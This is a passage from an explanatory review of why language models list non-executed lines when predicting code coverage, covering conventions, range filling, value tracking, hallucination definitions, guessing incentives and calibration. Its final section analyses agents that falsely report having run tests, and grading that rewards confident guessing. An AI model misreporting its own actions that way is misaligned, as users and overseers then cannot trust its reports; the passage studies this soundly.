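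Grok-4 best fits the explanation that models fill a gap in the instructions with their own convention, because its mistakes with non-executable lines seemed to recur on every attempt. Hasanov and colleagues instead attribute the error to faulty parsing of the program. They had a separate category for models that misread the prompt, but the annotators would have had little reason to use it here, because filling a gap in the instructions is not misreading them.

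Another of their experiments gives mixed evidence. It used a longer prompt, from an earlier system called CRISPE, that lists feasible coverage results for the model to choose from. Such a list reveals much of the tool's convention. Without the list, GPT-5 Mini's score fell by 25 per cent and Grok-4's by "677.6%". A score can't fall by more than 100 per cent, so the second figure is presumably the fall as a share of the lower score. If so, Grok-4 scored at most 13 per cent with the long prompt and no list.

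A convention clash can't explain most of the fall, because the ordinary DexBench prompt has no such list either, and Grok-4 was right 81 per cent of the time with that prompt. Something else about the long prompt must be responsible, and Hasanov and colleagues suggest its complexity.

Besides stating the rule in the prompt, a tester could ask the model, in a separate conversation and without giving an input, which lines of the program are executable. A model that lists line 6 as executable and also reports that it ran has a different convention from the tool's. If the model leaves line 6 off the list but still reports that it ran, a difference in convention can't explain the error.

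### Is a clash of conventions a hallucination?

*When is LLM-Based Program Reasoning Correct?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of failure that people often call hallucination. In a "prompting failure", the model reasons correctly from assumptions that the person asking did not share. In a reasoning error, the model's assumptions are reasonable but its conclusion doesn't follow from them. Liu and colleagues think only reasoning errors are close to the classical meaning of hallucination.

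One of their examples comes from cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. One of its small functions writes a character into a block of memory without checking for space. A model that sees only this function may warn that it could write past the end of the block, and the warning is right for the function alone. The cURL developers were also right to reject it, because they assume that the calling code has already checked for space, as it is required to do.

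To test the distinction, Liu and colleagues collected 27 false claims about programs, 12 of them from rejected cURL bug reports. For each claim, they had an agent running GPT-5.4 try to build a complete program that made the claim true. In 11 cases it succeeded only by assuming something unrealistic, such as several threads using data that cURL never shares between threads. When the researchers added the missing assumptions to the prompt, the agent could no longer build a supporting program for any of the 27. They wrote these additions to match what the developers had assumed, so the result partly follows from how they chose them. It still shows that a false claim can rest on an unstated assumption and disappear once someone states that assumption.

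Their study is about incomplete code, whereas a coverage question usually comes with the whole program. But the DexBench prompt does not define one of its words. This is closer to misinterpreted instructions, which Liu and colleagues also count among prompting failures.

On this view, a model that answers 1, 4, 6, 7, 8 for `label(25)` may not have hallucinated. It followed the program correctly and took "executable" to include the `else:` of the branch that ran. The prompt is at fault because it didn't say whether to count such lines.

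Ambiguity in the word "executable" can't explain all of these errors. Coverage tools disagree about whether some docstrings and brackets are executable, but none treats an ordinary comment that way, so no convention justifies listing line 3. And if a model lists `else:` in one program but omits it in another with the same structure, no single reading of the word makes both answers right.

Whether the error is a hallucination therefore depends on the line. If the prompt doesn't define "executable", consistently listing an `else:` or a closing bracket is better described as a prompting failure. Listing a comment or a statement after a `return` is also a hallucination in Liu and colleagues' sense. The DexBench labels don't separate these kinds of line, so it is unclear how many of the cases labelled "Hallucination" are hallucinations in that sense. The distinction matters less to someone relying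 on the model's answer, because a list that doesn't match the coverage record can mislead them either way.

### Assuming that code runs

Most lines in short programs run. In CoverageEval, for example, 92 per cent of the labels are "executed". A model that can't determine whether a line ran will therefore usually be correct if it answers "executed", and scoring that rewards guessing could reinforce this habit.

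Training on source code may do little to correct the assumption. *CodeAlchemy* (Gupta, Prasad and Panda, 2026) argues that predicting the next piece of raw code teaches a model syntax but not behaviour. A model that has read `for i in range(n):` many times has learned what text usually follows it, but not which values `i` takes or when the loop stops. Source files also don't mark the lines that never run.

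This explanation fits unreachable code better than comments. A `print` statement nearly always runs, so a model relying on that pattern would report line 9 of `label` as executed. Comments never run, so a model would report them by default only if it applied the same base rate to every line, regardless of content.

The explanation also predicts that models will often report missed lines, such as line 5, as executed. The commercial models in DexBench made almost no control-flow errors, so a general habit of assuming that code runs is unlikely to be the main cause for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which over-reported lines in the Java study, fits the explanation better. The open models in DexBench, whose errors are unlabeled, may also have the habit.

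To test whether models assume by default that lines were executed, a tester could use programs in which most lines don't run. *LongReasonArena* contains an example, a path-finding program that returns −1 if the start is blocked. A faulty input generator produced only blocked starts, so the long search after that check never ran. Several worked examples like this in the prompt would show the model that "executed" is a poor default. If the model then falsely reported fewer lines of every kind as executed, the default was probably contributing to the errors. The examples could not include comments or bare `else:` lines, since those would also teach the model the tool's convention.

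### Filling in a range

People often describe execution in ranges, as in "lines 4 to 8 run". If a model does the same and then lists every number in the range, it includes any comments, blank lines and brackets in between. A model could also start counting as it writes the list, because 4 usually follows 1, 2, 3. The DexBench prompt requires a list of line numbers in ascending order, which may encourage both habits.

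This is still conjecture, and the DexBench labels count against part of it. If a model had identified the right lines in its reasoning and filled in the gaps only in the final list, the annotators would have labeled the error "Misreporting Final Output". They used that label only five times in coverage prediction, so any filling must have happened mostly within the reasoning.

If range filling causes the error, the false lines should lie between lines that ran. The model should usually report all or none of a block of four comments in such a gap, and it should report blank lines as often as comments. Blank lines are especially useful for distinguishing range filling from other explanations because no coverage convention treats them as executable, and they contain no text that could mislead a model.

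If line 9 in `label` is the last line of the file, range filling can't explain why a model lists it, because no later line ran. But in many DexBench programs a test assertion follows the function, so a statement after the last `return` would lie between executed lines, and range filling could explain the error.

To test the explanation, a researcher could print irregular numbers beside the lines, such as 3, 8, 15 and 21. The model could still read each number, but it could no longer fill a gap by counting. Errors caused by a convention clash should persist, because the model would still look up the number of the `else:` line and list it.

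### Losing count of lines

A model may identify the statements that ran but misnumber them. If it skipped the docstring when numbering the lines of `label`, every later number would be one too low, and the correct answer of 1, 4, 7, 8 would become 1, 3, 6, 7. Lines 3 and 6 are a comment and a bare `else:`, so the answer would include non-executable lines even though the model traced the run correctly.

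Models sometimes miscount. Abdollahi and colleagues describe a list of 50 a's and 50 b's in which Gemini 2.5 Flash counted 48 of each. But miscounting is a weak explanation for the DexBench errors, because the prompt numbers every line and the model only has to copy the number. It is a more plausible explanation when a model has to number code that it has just changed, as GPT-5 did in the study by Cai and colleagues.

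When a model misnumbers a line, the wrong number usually replaces the right one. An answer such as 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 has an extra line but omits nothing, so a numbering slip is unlikely to have caused it. Having the model copy each line's text beside its number would settle most cases. If the answer reads "6: y = x * 2", the model identified the right statement but gave it the wrong number.

### Losing track of values

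Models' best-documented way of misjudging a program is getting a value wrong while tracing it. A wrong value can make the model follow the wrong branch and report lines that did not run.

Abdollahi and colleagues made the most detailed study of such errors. They used 427 Python programs, 164 from HumanEval+ and 263 from medium or hard programming contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Each program had five regular inputs, five extreme but legal ones and two invalid ones. DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each predicted the result for every input, making 20,496 predictions in all.

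On the regular and extreme inputs, the models were wrong 1,424 times, or about 8 per cent of the time. Three researchers read the reasoning behind the wrong answers and marked the statement where the reasoning first departed from the real run, then the kind of error that explained the whole failure. In 746 cases, slightly over half, the reasoning first went wrong at a basic statement such as an assignment or an arithmetic update. The table shows the researchers' published counts, summed across the four models.

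| Kind of error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Gemini calculated 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Claude took a loop with no repetitions to run 11 times |
| Misreported answer | 116 | Gemini reached the right string but wrote down another |
| Skipped statement | 113 | Gemini left out updates to a value inside a loop |
| Unchecked step | 99 | Claude took 2,639 to be prime, though it is 7 × 13 × 29 |
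| Misread input | 97 | A model misread a string or its length |
| Control flow | 89 | DeepSeek-R1 continued a loop that should have stopped |
| Misjudged library function | 55 | Claude gave the wrong result for a hash function |
| Hallucination | 34 | Claude invented large numbers instead of computing them |

(The paper's summary names control-flow errors as one of the two most common kinds after computation errors, but by these counts they rank seventh.)

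Most of these errors need not change a coverage answer, since a wrong sum matters only if a later condition depends on it. In the indexing example, however, the loop began with `for i in range(-11, 0, -1)`, which tells Python to start at −11 and count down for as long as the number is above 0. Since −11 is already below 0, the body never runs, and its lines count as missed rather than unreachable. Claude treated the loop as running for every number from −11 to −1, so in a coverage answer it would presumably have reported the body as executed.

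Abdollahi and colleagues also tried correcting the values in 439 failures caused by computation errors. They ran the miscalculated expression in Python and gave the model the right value, along with its own correct reasoning up to that point. The number of wrong answers fell to 181. In some of the remaining failures, the model made a second mistake about a loop or branch. In others, it didn't use the corrected value or made a new error.

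This is the nearest thing to direct evidence that a wrong value causes a model to misreport a run. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison in which the models tried again without help, because some would probably have succeeded. A version of this experiment for coverage could give the model the value of every variable at each condition. If the model still listed lines that were not run, losing track of values could not be the reason.

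### Longer runs

A longer run gives a model more chances to lose track of a value. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* compares 2,397 pairs of output predictions, each made by a model for a short and a long run of the same Python program. The model was right only on the short run in 528 pairs and only on the long run in 147, so accuracy was about 16 percentage points lower on the long runs.

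Predicting values in the middle of a run was harder still. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning set to high, gave the right output for 92 per cent of the short runs but the right values inside the loop for only 53 per cent of the long ones. The hardest cases used a library routine for optimising flows through a network. The best of the seven model settings answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the others answered none correctly.

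The study doesn't establish that models keep a running record of the variables, or that such a record decays as the run gets longer. A longer input can also change the branches taken, the size of the numbers and the length of the answer. The researchers tested whether errors rose with the total amount of data the program held over the run, beyond the effects of the run's length and the data's peak size, and found no evidence that they did. A model might also skip the steps by recognising a familiar algorithm or finding a formula, and accuracy scores don't show which method it used.

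Abdollahi and colleagues also found no consistent link between errors and cyclomatic complexity, which rises with the number of branches in a program. They report a lower average complexity for the programs on which models failed, 2.78 against 4.10. This is odd because the models failed more often on LiveCodeBench, the more complex of the two collections.

TraceEval, the benchmark in Gupta and colleagues, requires a model to predict the whole record of events in a program's run, such as a branch taken or a variable changed, rather than just the output or a few values. To produce these records, the researchers had a language model rewrite source files so that they printed the events as they ran. They ran each program three times and discarded those whose records were empty or differed between runs. A record can be up to 300 lines long. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without tools, predicted the whole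 record exactly for 5.6 per cent of the tasks.

That figure comes from unusually hard tasks. Gupta and colleagues first tested two smaller models on the candidate tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (at two reasoning settings) and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They removed tasks on which every score was below 5 per cent, then kept the 75 hardest of the rest in each of 14 languages. Claude's partial score, based on matching pairs of consecutive lines, was 30.8 per cent, so Claude often got some of the record right. The task is also stricter than coverage prediction, which ignores values and order.

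Even if models often lose track of values in long runs, this explains only some false lines. Even completely wrong values would not explain why a model lists a comment, or line 9 of `label`, since both branches return regardless of the value of `x`. Lost values would best explain missed lines and unreachable lines behind conditions that can never be true, where a wrong value may make the condition look satisfied.

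### Believing names and comments

A model may infer what a program does from its wording instead of tracing its execution. The `print("done")` on line 9 of `label` looks like the natural end of the function. The comment on line 3, "zero gets its own word", describes a rule the program follows, so a model might list the comment as a step that ran.

Wording influences models' predictions about programs. In experiments by Lam and colleagues, misleading comments lowered models' accuracy, even though comments never run. Liu and colleagues summarize earlier findings that meaningful names improve models' analysis of code and that obfuscation makes it worse. They suggest that a name narrows what the model assumes about code it can't see.

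Older models relied heavily on familiar patterns. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave five models the low-level code that a compiler produced from 164 C++ programs. GPT-4 did best, but it correctly reconstructed all the possible paths through only 39 of the programs. When the models translated the code back into C++, they sometimes left out whole `if` statements inside loops. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models recognised patterns and guessed the missing details. These models are long out of date, and their clearest failures were omissions, the opposite of hallucinated execution.

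None of this evidence concerns lists of executed lines, so the link to hallucinated execution is conjecture. The link would be easy to test by changing the text of a line without changing what runs. If a model lists line 9 less often when that line is `print("never shown")`, the wording affected its answer.

A tester could make an even cleaner comparison by replacing the comment on line 3 with disabled code, such as `# y = x * 2`. If appearance influences the model, it should list the disabled code more often than the English comment. Range filling predicts no difference, because both comments occupy the same gap.

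### Which explanations fit which lines

The six explanations differ in which false lines they could account for, and most of the direct evidence concerns tasks other than coverage prediction.

| Explanation | Comments and docstrings | Bare `else:` and brackets | Unreachable lines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different convention | Docstrings only | Yes | No | Indirect, from Grok-4's repeated errors |
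| Assuming that code runs | Unlikely | Unlikely | Yes | Mixed |
| Filling in a range | Yes | Yes | If a later line ran | Conjecture |
| Losing count | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak where the prompt shows line numbers |
| Losing track of values | No | No | Behind impossible conditions | Strong for outputs and values |
| Misleading text | Possibly | No | Possibly | Strong for outputs, none for line lists |

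For the commercial models in DexBench, a different convention and range filling seem the most likely causes. These models rarely chose the wrong branch, which is evidence against lost values and a general assumption that code runs, and they did not have to count lines. Only range filling would add blank lines and ordinary comments, so anyone with the models' original answers could distinguish the two causes without a new experiment. If the false lines are nearly all `else:` and brackets, much of the error is a disagreement about what to count. Many blank lines would instead suggest that the models listed lines carelessly, even where they had followed the program correctly.

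Coverage conventions and losing track of a variable's value don't explain why models report statements after a `return` as executed. The remaining possible causes are an assumption that code runs, misleading text, line-numbering mistakes, and, where later code ran, filling in the whole range of lines up to it. No study has measured how often models report these lines as executed, so it is too early to choose between these causes.

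## How does it relate to other hallucinations and to overconfidence?

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed along with language models. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers in automatic summarization then used it for any passage that the source document didn't support, even a true one. As models became more capable, it also came to mean fluent but false statements about the world.

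These meanings can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a model reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This answer is true but contradicts the passage.

This conflict rarely arises in coverage prediction. A model that lists line 3 of `label` as executed contradicts its prompt, where line 3 is a comment, and makes a false statement about the run. The usual term for this error is an "intrinsic" hallucination, which contradicts the source, as opposed to an "extrinsic" one, which adds something the source can't confirm.

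### Coverage as a reference for truth

Liu, Gangal and colleagues propose one definition for all these uses. The designer of a test first chooses a "reference world model", which determines what is true. The designer also specifies which part of it the model can see, and which source prevails if two disagree. A model hallucinates if its output contains at least one claim that is false by this reference. The reference can be a document, a database or an executable program, so the definition fits coverage prediction easily:

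| Part of the definition | For `label(25)` |
|---|---|
| Reference | The program, the call, Python's rules and the coverage tool's rules |
| What the model can see | The program and the call |
| Rule for conflicts | The program's behaviour overrides its comments and names |
| Claims | One for each listed line, such as "line 3 ran" |

Few tasks have as clear a reference answer as coverage prediction. To check a biography written by a model, someone has to divide the prose into separate claims, find sources and decide which to trust. A coverage answer is already a list of claims, and running the program once settles nearly all of them. The rest depend mostly on the coverage tool's conventions, which the prompt may not state.

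The definition is broader than hallucinated execution because it also covers a model that lists line 5, which could have run but didn't. Whether it covers a model that omits line 7 depends on how the scorer extracts claims from the answer. If the prompt asks for every executed line, leaving out line 7 falsely implies that it did not run. If the scorer considers only the numbers on the list, the omission doesn't count as a claim. Liu, Gangal and colleagues leave this choice to the test designer.

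The paper's definition is less clear about copying mistakes, such as writing 6 instead of 7 after working out the right lines. Under the formal definition, this is a hallucination because the output contains a false claim. But elsewhere the paper uses the word only for errors that come from a wrong picture of the world, which would exclude copying mistakes because the model had the right picture.

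### Code hallucination in the usual sense

In software research, "code hallucination" normally refers to a fault in code that a model has written. Tian, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *CodeHalu*, define it as generated code that looks plausible but doesn't run as expected or doesn't meet the requirements. They had 17 models solve programming problems, ran the solutions on test cases and sorted the failures into four types:

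| Type | What goes wrong in the generated code |
|---|---|
| Mapping | It misuses a data type or reads an array position that doesn't exist |
| Naming | It uses an undefined variable or imports a module that doesn't exist |
| Resource | It runs out of memory, overflows a number or fails to stop a loop properly |
| Logic | It gives the wrong result or degenerates into repetition |

Each type has two subtypes, except that the table merges them here. The resulting benchmark has 8,883 samples from 699 tasks.

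Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs*, reviewed 60 papers and grouped the errors differently, into false knowledge about a language or library, failure to follow the request, and incompatibility with the environment where the code has to run. The survey's scope includes code reasoning, but the examples in its classification are all of generated code.

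Hallucinated execution is an error in a model's account of a program, and it can occur even when the program is correct. Faulty code may crash or fail a test, but a false list of executed lines produces no error message, so someone has to compare it with a real run to find the error.

*Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) classifies hallucinations by the visible fault in the code, and its "code smell" category includes dead and unreachable code. If a model wrote `label` with the unreachable `print` on line 9, that line would count as a hallucination in this classification. If another model read the function and reported that line 9 ran, that would be hallucinated execution. A model could easily make the first error without the second, by writing the useless line and later explaining correctly that it never runs.

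Gao and colleagues also try to separate hallucinations from ordinary mistakes. They argue that both produce wrong output, but only a hallucination is confident and unfounded. This distinction is hard to apply because a failed test or a wrong list shows only that the model was wrong. Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by treating code errors as a subset of hallucinations, and they don't measure confidence.

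### Does grading reward guessing?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why models state falsehoods instead of expressing uncertainty. The first part of the argument covers how models first learn from text, and the second covers how developers later train and test them.

The first part starts with facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model can't work out a birthday that it has barely seen. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model trained only on that text to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. This doesn't carry over to coverage, because the lines that run follow from the program and the rules of the language, so a model isn't missing any fact it needs to see that line 3 is a comment.

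Another of their examples is closer to hallucinated execution. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts, although the prompt contained everything needed for the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got it right by spelling out the word. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a model poorly suited to the task, partly because models read text in chunks of several letters. Hallucinated execution is also a failure to process what is in the prompt, although models can read a comment sign more easily than they can count letters.

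They also prove that, in their setting, a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges whether an output is valid. Because this is a minimum, the result allows for a model that can identify a comment when asked but still lists it as executed, though it doesn't explain why this happens.

The second part concerns incentives. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing is then always a better strategy than admitting doubt, because a guess might earn the point. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade this way. They argue that models tuned to do well on such tests learn to guess.

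Coverage prediction with exact match is a strict case of this. The answer must be a list of numbers, with no way to mark a line as doubtful, and leaving a line out counts as predicting that it did not run. A model that got seven lines right and said it was unsure about the other two would score zero, the same as a model that got all nine wrong.

But this incentive doesn't favour adding lines over omitting them. If a model treats the lines as independent, its best strategy under exact match is to list the lines to which it gives more than a 50 per cent chance of having run. It gains nothing by listing a comment to which it gives a 10 per cent chance. The incentive can explain why a model lists a line at 60 per cent without mentioning the uncertainty, but not why it would give 60 per cent to a line that contains nothing to run.

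F1 is different because a model can score higher by listing lines that probably did not run. Suppose a model is certain that one line ran and gives each of three others an independent 45 per cent chance of having run. Its expected F1 is 0.64 if it lists only the certain line and 0.72 if it lists all four. A developer who trained a model to maximise F1 on hard programs could therefore teach it to over-report. Whether any developer has done so is unknown.

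Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, and for 0.75 it is 3. (The paper gives 2 for the second case, which doesn't match its formula.)

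A tester could apply the same rule to each line of a program by allowing three labels: ran, did not run and unsure. Suppose the target is 0.75 and a model gives line 2 of `label` a 60 per cent chance of having run and line 6 a 70 per cent chance. It is right about the other seven lines and more than 75 per cent sure of each. If it has to label every line as ran or did not run, it gets lines 2 and 6 wrong and scores 7 − 6 = 1, but if it can mark them as unsure, it scores 7.

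Liu, Gangal and colleagues object that expressing doubt better doesn't correct a model's picture of the world. In their example, an agent's picture of a web page leaves out the "Submit" button. The agent may honestly report that it is unsure how to continue, but it still can't complete the task. Similarly, a model that marks line 6 as uncertain avoids a false statement, but its user still doesn't know whether the line counts as executed.

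### Why a wrong list is not proof of overconfidence

Overconfidence is a mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right, so detecting it requires a probability. A bare list of lines doesn't provide one, because line 6 would appear the same way whether the model's confidence in it was 51 or 99 per cent.

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) describes three ways to get a probability from a model, each with a drawback. A tester can ask the model to state one, but the number may reflect habits of wording more than real uncertainty. The tester can also use the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, but only if the provider makes them available. The third way is to collect many answers and measure how often they agree, which takes a lot of computation.

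Agreement can also mislead, because a model can be consistently wrong. If four out of five answers to `label(25)` include the comment on line 3, the implied probability is 0.8. But a model that repeats the same mistake every time, as Grok-4 often seemed to do in DexBench, would have an implied probability of 1 for a line that can't run.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines a model as *calibrated* if its predictions made with confidence *p* are correct with frequency *p*, for every *p*. If a calibrated model gives each of 100 lines a 70 per cent chance of having run, about 70 of them should have run.

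The *Brier score* measures how far the probabilities are from what happened. For *n* lines, where *p* is the probability given to a line and *y* is 1 if the line ran and 0 if it did not, the score is:

Brier score = (1/*n*) × sum of (*p* − *y*)²

Zero is perfect, and a model that gives every line 0.5 scores 0.25.

### A good average that hides the fault

Suppose a model gives these probabilities for `label(25)`:

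| Line | Probability that it ran | Did it run? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, 8 | 0.99 each | Yes | 0.0001 each |
| 2 (docstring) | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
| 3 (comment) | 0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| 5 (missed) | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 |
| 6 (`else:`) | 0.7 | No | 0.49 |
| 9 (unreachable) | 0.2 | No | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.9029, so the Brier score over all nine lines is 0.10. That looks good. Giving every line the same probability of 4/9, the share that ran, would have scored 0.25. Separating the lines by kind gives a different picture:

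| Kind of line | Average probability | Share that ran | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executable (1, 4, 5, 7, 8) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.0006 |
| Non-executable (2, 3, 6) | 0.47 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Unreachable (9) | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |

On non-executable lines, the model scores 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving each line a probability of 0.5. Its average over all lines is only 0.10 because it is nearly perfect on the six executable ones.

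These nine probabilities don't establish that the model is overconfident in general. A model that gives 0.7 to one line that did not run hasn't necessarily made a mistake, just as a forecaster who gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on a dry day hasn't. The tester would need many programs to find out. Bare `else:` lines would soon show a clear pattern, because under the usual rules they never count as executed. A model that keeps giving them 0.7 is overconfident about them, whether it has misunderstood the program or only the coverage tool's conventions.

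Good calibration on average can hide hallucinated execution. Suppose a model gives each of 100 lines a 0.7 probability of having run. Seventy are ordinary statements, all of which ran, and 30 are bare `else:` lines, none of which did. Since 70 per cent of the lines ran, the model seems perfectly calibrated, but 0.7 is too low for every statement and too high for every `else:`.

*Multicalibration* addresses this problem by requiring probabilities to be accurate within groups as well as overall. In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) tested four versions on generated code, accounting for factors such as problem complexity, code length and programming language. For coverage prediction, the natural groups would be the kinds of line.

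### Confidence in predictions about execution

*Open the Oyster*, by Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), is the study closest to hallucinated execution. They gave six models the REval questions, including those about whether a chosen statement runs for a given input, and had each model state the percentage chance that its answer was right. They then tried two other prompts. In one, they told the model to imagine its answer was wrong and then reassess its confidence. In the other, they gave the question and answer to the same model in a new conversation, as if someone else had written the answer.

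These are the Brier scores for the coverage question, where lower is better:

| Model | First stated confidence | After imagining an error | In a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.032 | 0.105 | 0.084 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.046 | 0.256 | 0.074 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.048 | 0.285 | 0.081 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.093 | 0.126 | 0.095 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.185 | 0.153 | 0.154 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.315 |

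Readers can work out each model's average confidence from another of the study's scores, which compares the model with a baseline calculated from that average. GPT-3.5 Turbo was overconfident: its average confidence was about 98 per cent, but it was right only about two-thirds of the time. DeepSeek-R1 was about 96 per cent confident on average and right about 96 per cent of the time. Newer models have superseded all six in the study, but DeepSeek-R1's result shows that language models are not inevitably overconfident about which lines run.

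Telling a model to imagine an error improved the scores of the two weakest models and worsened those of the other four. Qwen3-14B's average confidence fell from about 95 per cent to about 50 per cent, even though its answers had not changed and most of them were right. Wang, Hu and colleagues consider such prompts more useful for strong models, which fits some of their results on other tasks but not these.

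Wang, Hu and colleagues also report what they call expected calibration error (ECE). This normally means sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence and measuring the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group. They instead take the gap between each answer's stated confidence and 1 if the answer was right, or 0 if it was wrong, and average the gaps. This version rewards exaggerated confidence. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time and always states 70 per cent has a normal ECE of zero but scores 0.42 by their formula, and it could improve that score to 0.30 by always claiming to be certain. The same change would worsen its Brier score from 0.21 to 0.30.

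DeepSeek-R1's Brier score was 0.232 for predicting which statement runs next, far worse than its 0.032 for predicting whether a given statement runs. A model can therefore be well calibrated on one question about a run and poorly on another about the same run, so good calibration on ordinary statements may not extend to comments and `else:` lines.

REval can't test that assumption because it has no questions about comments. The published averages also combine false reports that a line ran with false reports that it did not. *Open the Oyster* measures confidence one line at a time, but it therefore provides no figure for hallucinated execution.

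Reasoning seems to help calibration on other tasks too. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* compared six reasoning models with models that do not reason at length, on six datasets, and found that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. In code generation, however, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *NeuroSym-Cal* that reasoning before writing code improves the code but makes uncertainty harder to estimate, a problem they call "confidence saturation".

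### Confidence in generated code

Research on confidence in generated code is about whether the code is correct, not whether a model has accurately described a run. Some of its methods would still apply to coverage prediction.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) compares training methods on four sets of programming problems. Models trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, solved 49.5 per cent of the problems on average and had an ECE of 0.315. Models trained with CREDO solved 50.4 per cent and had an ECE of 0.138. Training can therefore make a model much better calibrated with almost no change in its accuracy. In coverage prediction, a model might likewise learn to give bare `else:` lines a lower probability and still misjudge the same branches.

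Andriushchenko, Garaev and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection in Automatic Code Generation*, estimated uncertainty for each line of generated code. They compared wrong solutions with correct ones and labelled the lines that differed as hallucinated. This can mislabel a line that is merely written differently. They then measured how well several methods ranked the hallucinated lines above the others, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

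| Method | Average over four models |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.256 |
| Perplexity, from the probabilities of the model's own words | 0.205 |
| Asking a model directly, without examples | 0.288 |
| Trained detector that reads the model's internal states | 0.678 |

The probabilities the model assigned to its words were no better than random numbers at detecting errors, and asking the model directly was only slightly better. A detector with access to the model's internal activity did much better, which suggests that this activity contains information about errors that the output doesn't show. The tested models were small or old by current standards. Nobody has shown that a similar detector could find false lines in a coverage answer, but the method suits the problem, and coverage records would provide cleaner labels than a comparison of two solutions.

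Sampling works better if the answers are programs that someone can run. He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, had models write ten programs for each task, ran them on ten inputs and measured how much their behaviour differed. With the better of their measures, a wrong program had a higher uncertainty score than a right one in more than 80 per cent of random pairs from LiveCodeBench, for all four models they tested there. On larger, more realistic tasks the figure was 67 per cent. These results show that the scores separate right from wrong programs, but not that they are calibrated, so a score of 0.3 doesn't mean a 30 per cent chance of error. Coverage answers are lists of lines, which can't be run, so a tester would have to compare the lists themselves.

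Platt scaling, a common way to correct badly calibrated probabilities, fits an S-shaped curve to past results and uses it to convert each stated probability into a new one. Wang, Hu and colleagues found that it improved several models' scores, especially when combined with the prompt to imagine an error. But *Does In-IDE Calibration of Large Language Models work at Scale?*, a study of more than 24 million interactions in programmers' editors, found that one general curve did not consistently make confidence more useful. Curves fitted to individual users could help if there was enough data. The study judged confidence by whether programmers accepted a suggestion, not by whether the code was right.

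A single curve would not fix the fault in the worked example either, because it maps equal probabilities to equal probabilities. If an ordinary statement and a bare `else:` both have a probability of 0.7, their probabilities will still be equal after the correction. A separate curve for each kind of line could give them different probabilities, but anyone who knows each line's kind could simply remove the non-executable lines.

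None of these studies collects a probability for every line of a coverage answer, so it is unknown whether models are overconfident about the non-executable lines they report. Collecting these probabilities may take some care. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a study of confidence in reasoning models, left out code because most of the models had difficulty giving code and a confidence level together. A tester could ask about one line per conversation, as REval does, but include comments, `else:` lines and unreachable statements. This would also change the task, because a model asked about a single line may notice that it is a comment. Asking some models for a full list of probabilities and others for one line at a time would show how much of the false confidence depends on judging the whole program at once.

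## How does it differ from falsely claiming to have run code?

Many language models now work as agents that edit files and run commands through tools, and they usually end a task by reporting what they did. An agent that writes "I ran the tests and they pass" without having started a test makes a false claim about its own action, which can be checked against the log of tool calls. Listing line 9 of `label` as executed is instead a false claim about a program, and a coverage record shows whether that line ran.

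The agent's sentence contains two claims, and either can be false without the other:

| What happened | "I ran the tests" | "They pass" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ran nothing, but the tests would pass | False | True |
| The agent ran the tests and one failed | True | False |
| The agent ran nothing, and one test would fail | False | False |

A claim that the tests pass is about the program, like a coverage prediction, so anyone with the program can check it later by running them. This doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests, which is a fact about the past and may be impossible to establish without a log.

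A model can make both errors in one answer. Suppose a model with no tools writes that it ran `label(25)` and saw lines 1, 4, 7, 8 and 9 execute. It ran nothing, and line 9 can't execute. If the model had left out line 9, a coverage benchmark would score the list as fully correct, but the claim to have run the code would still be false.

### The o3 investigation

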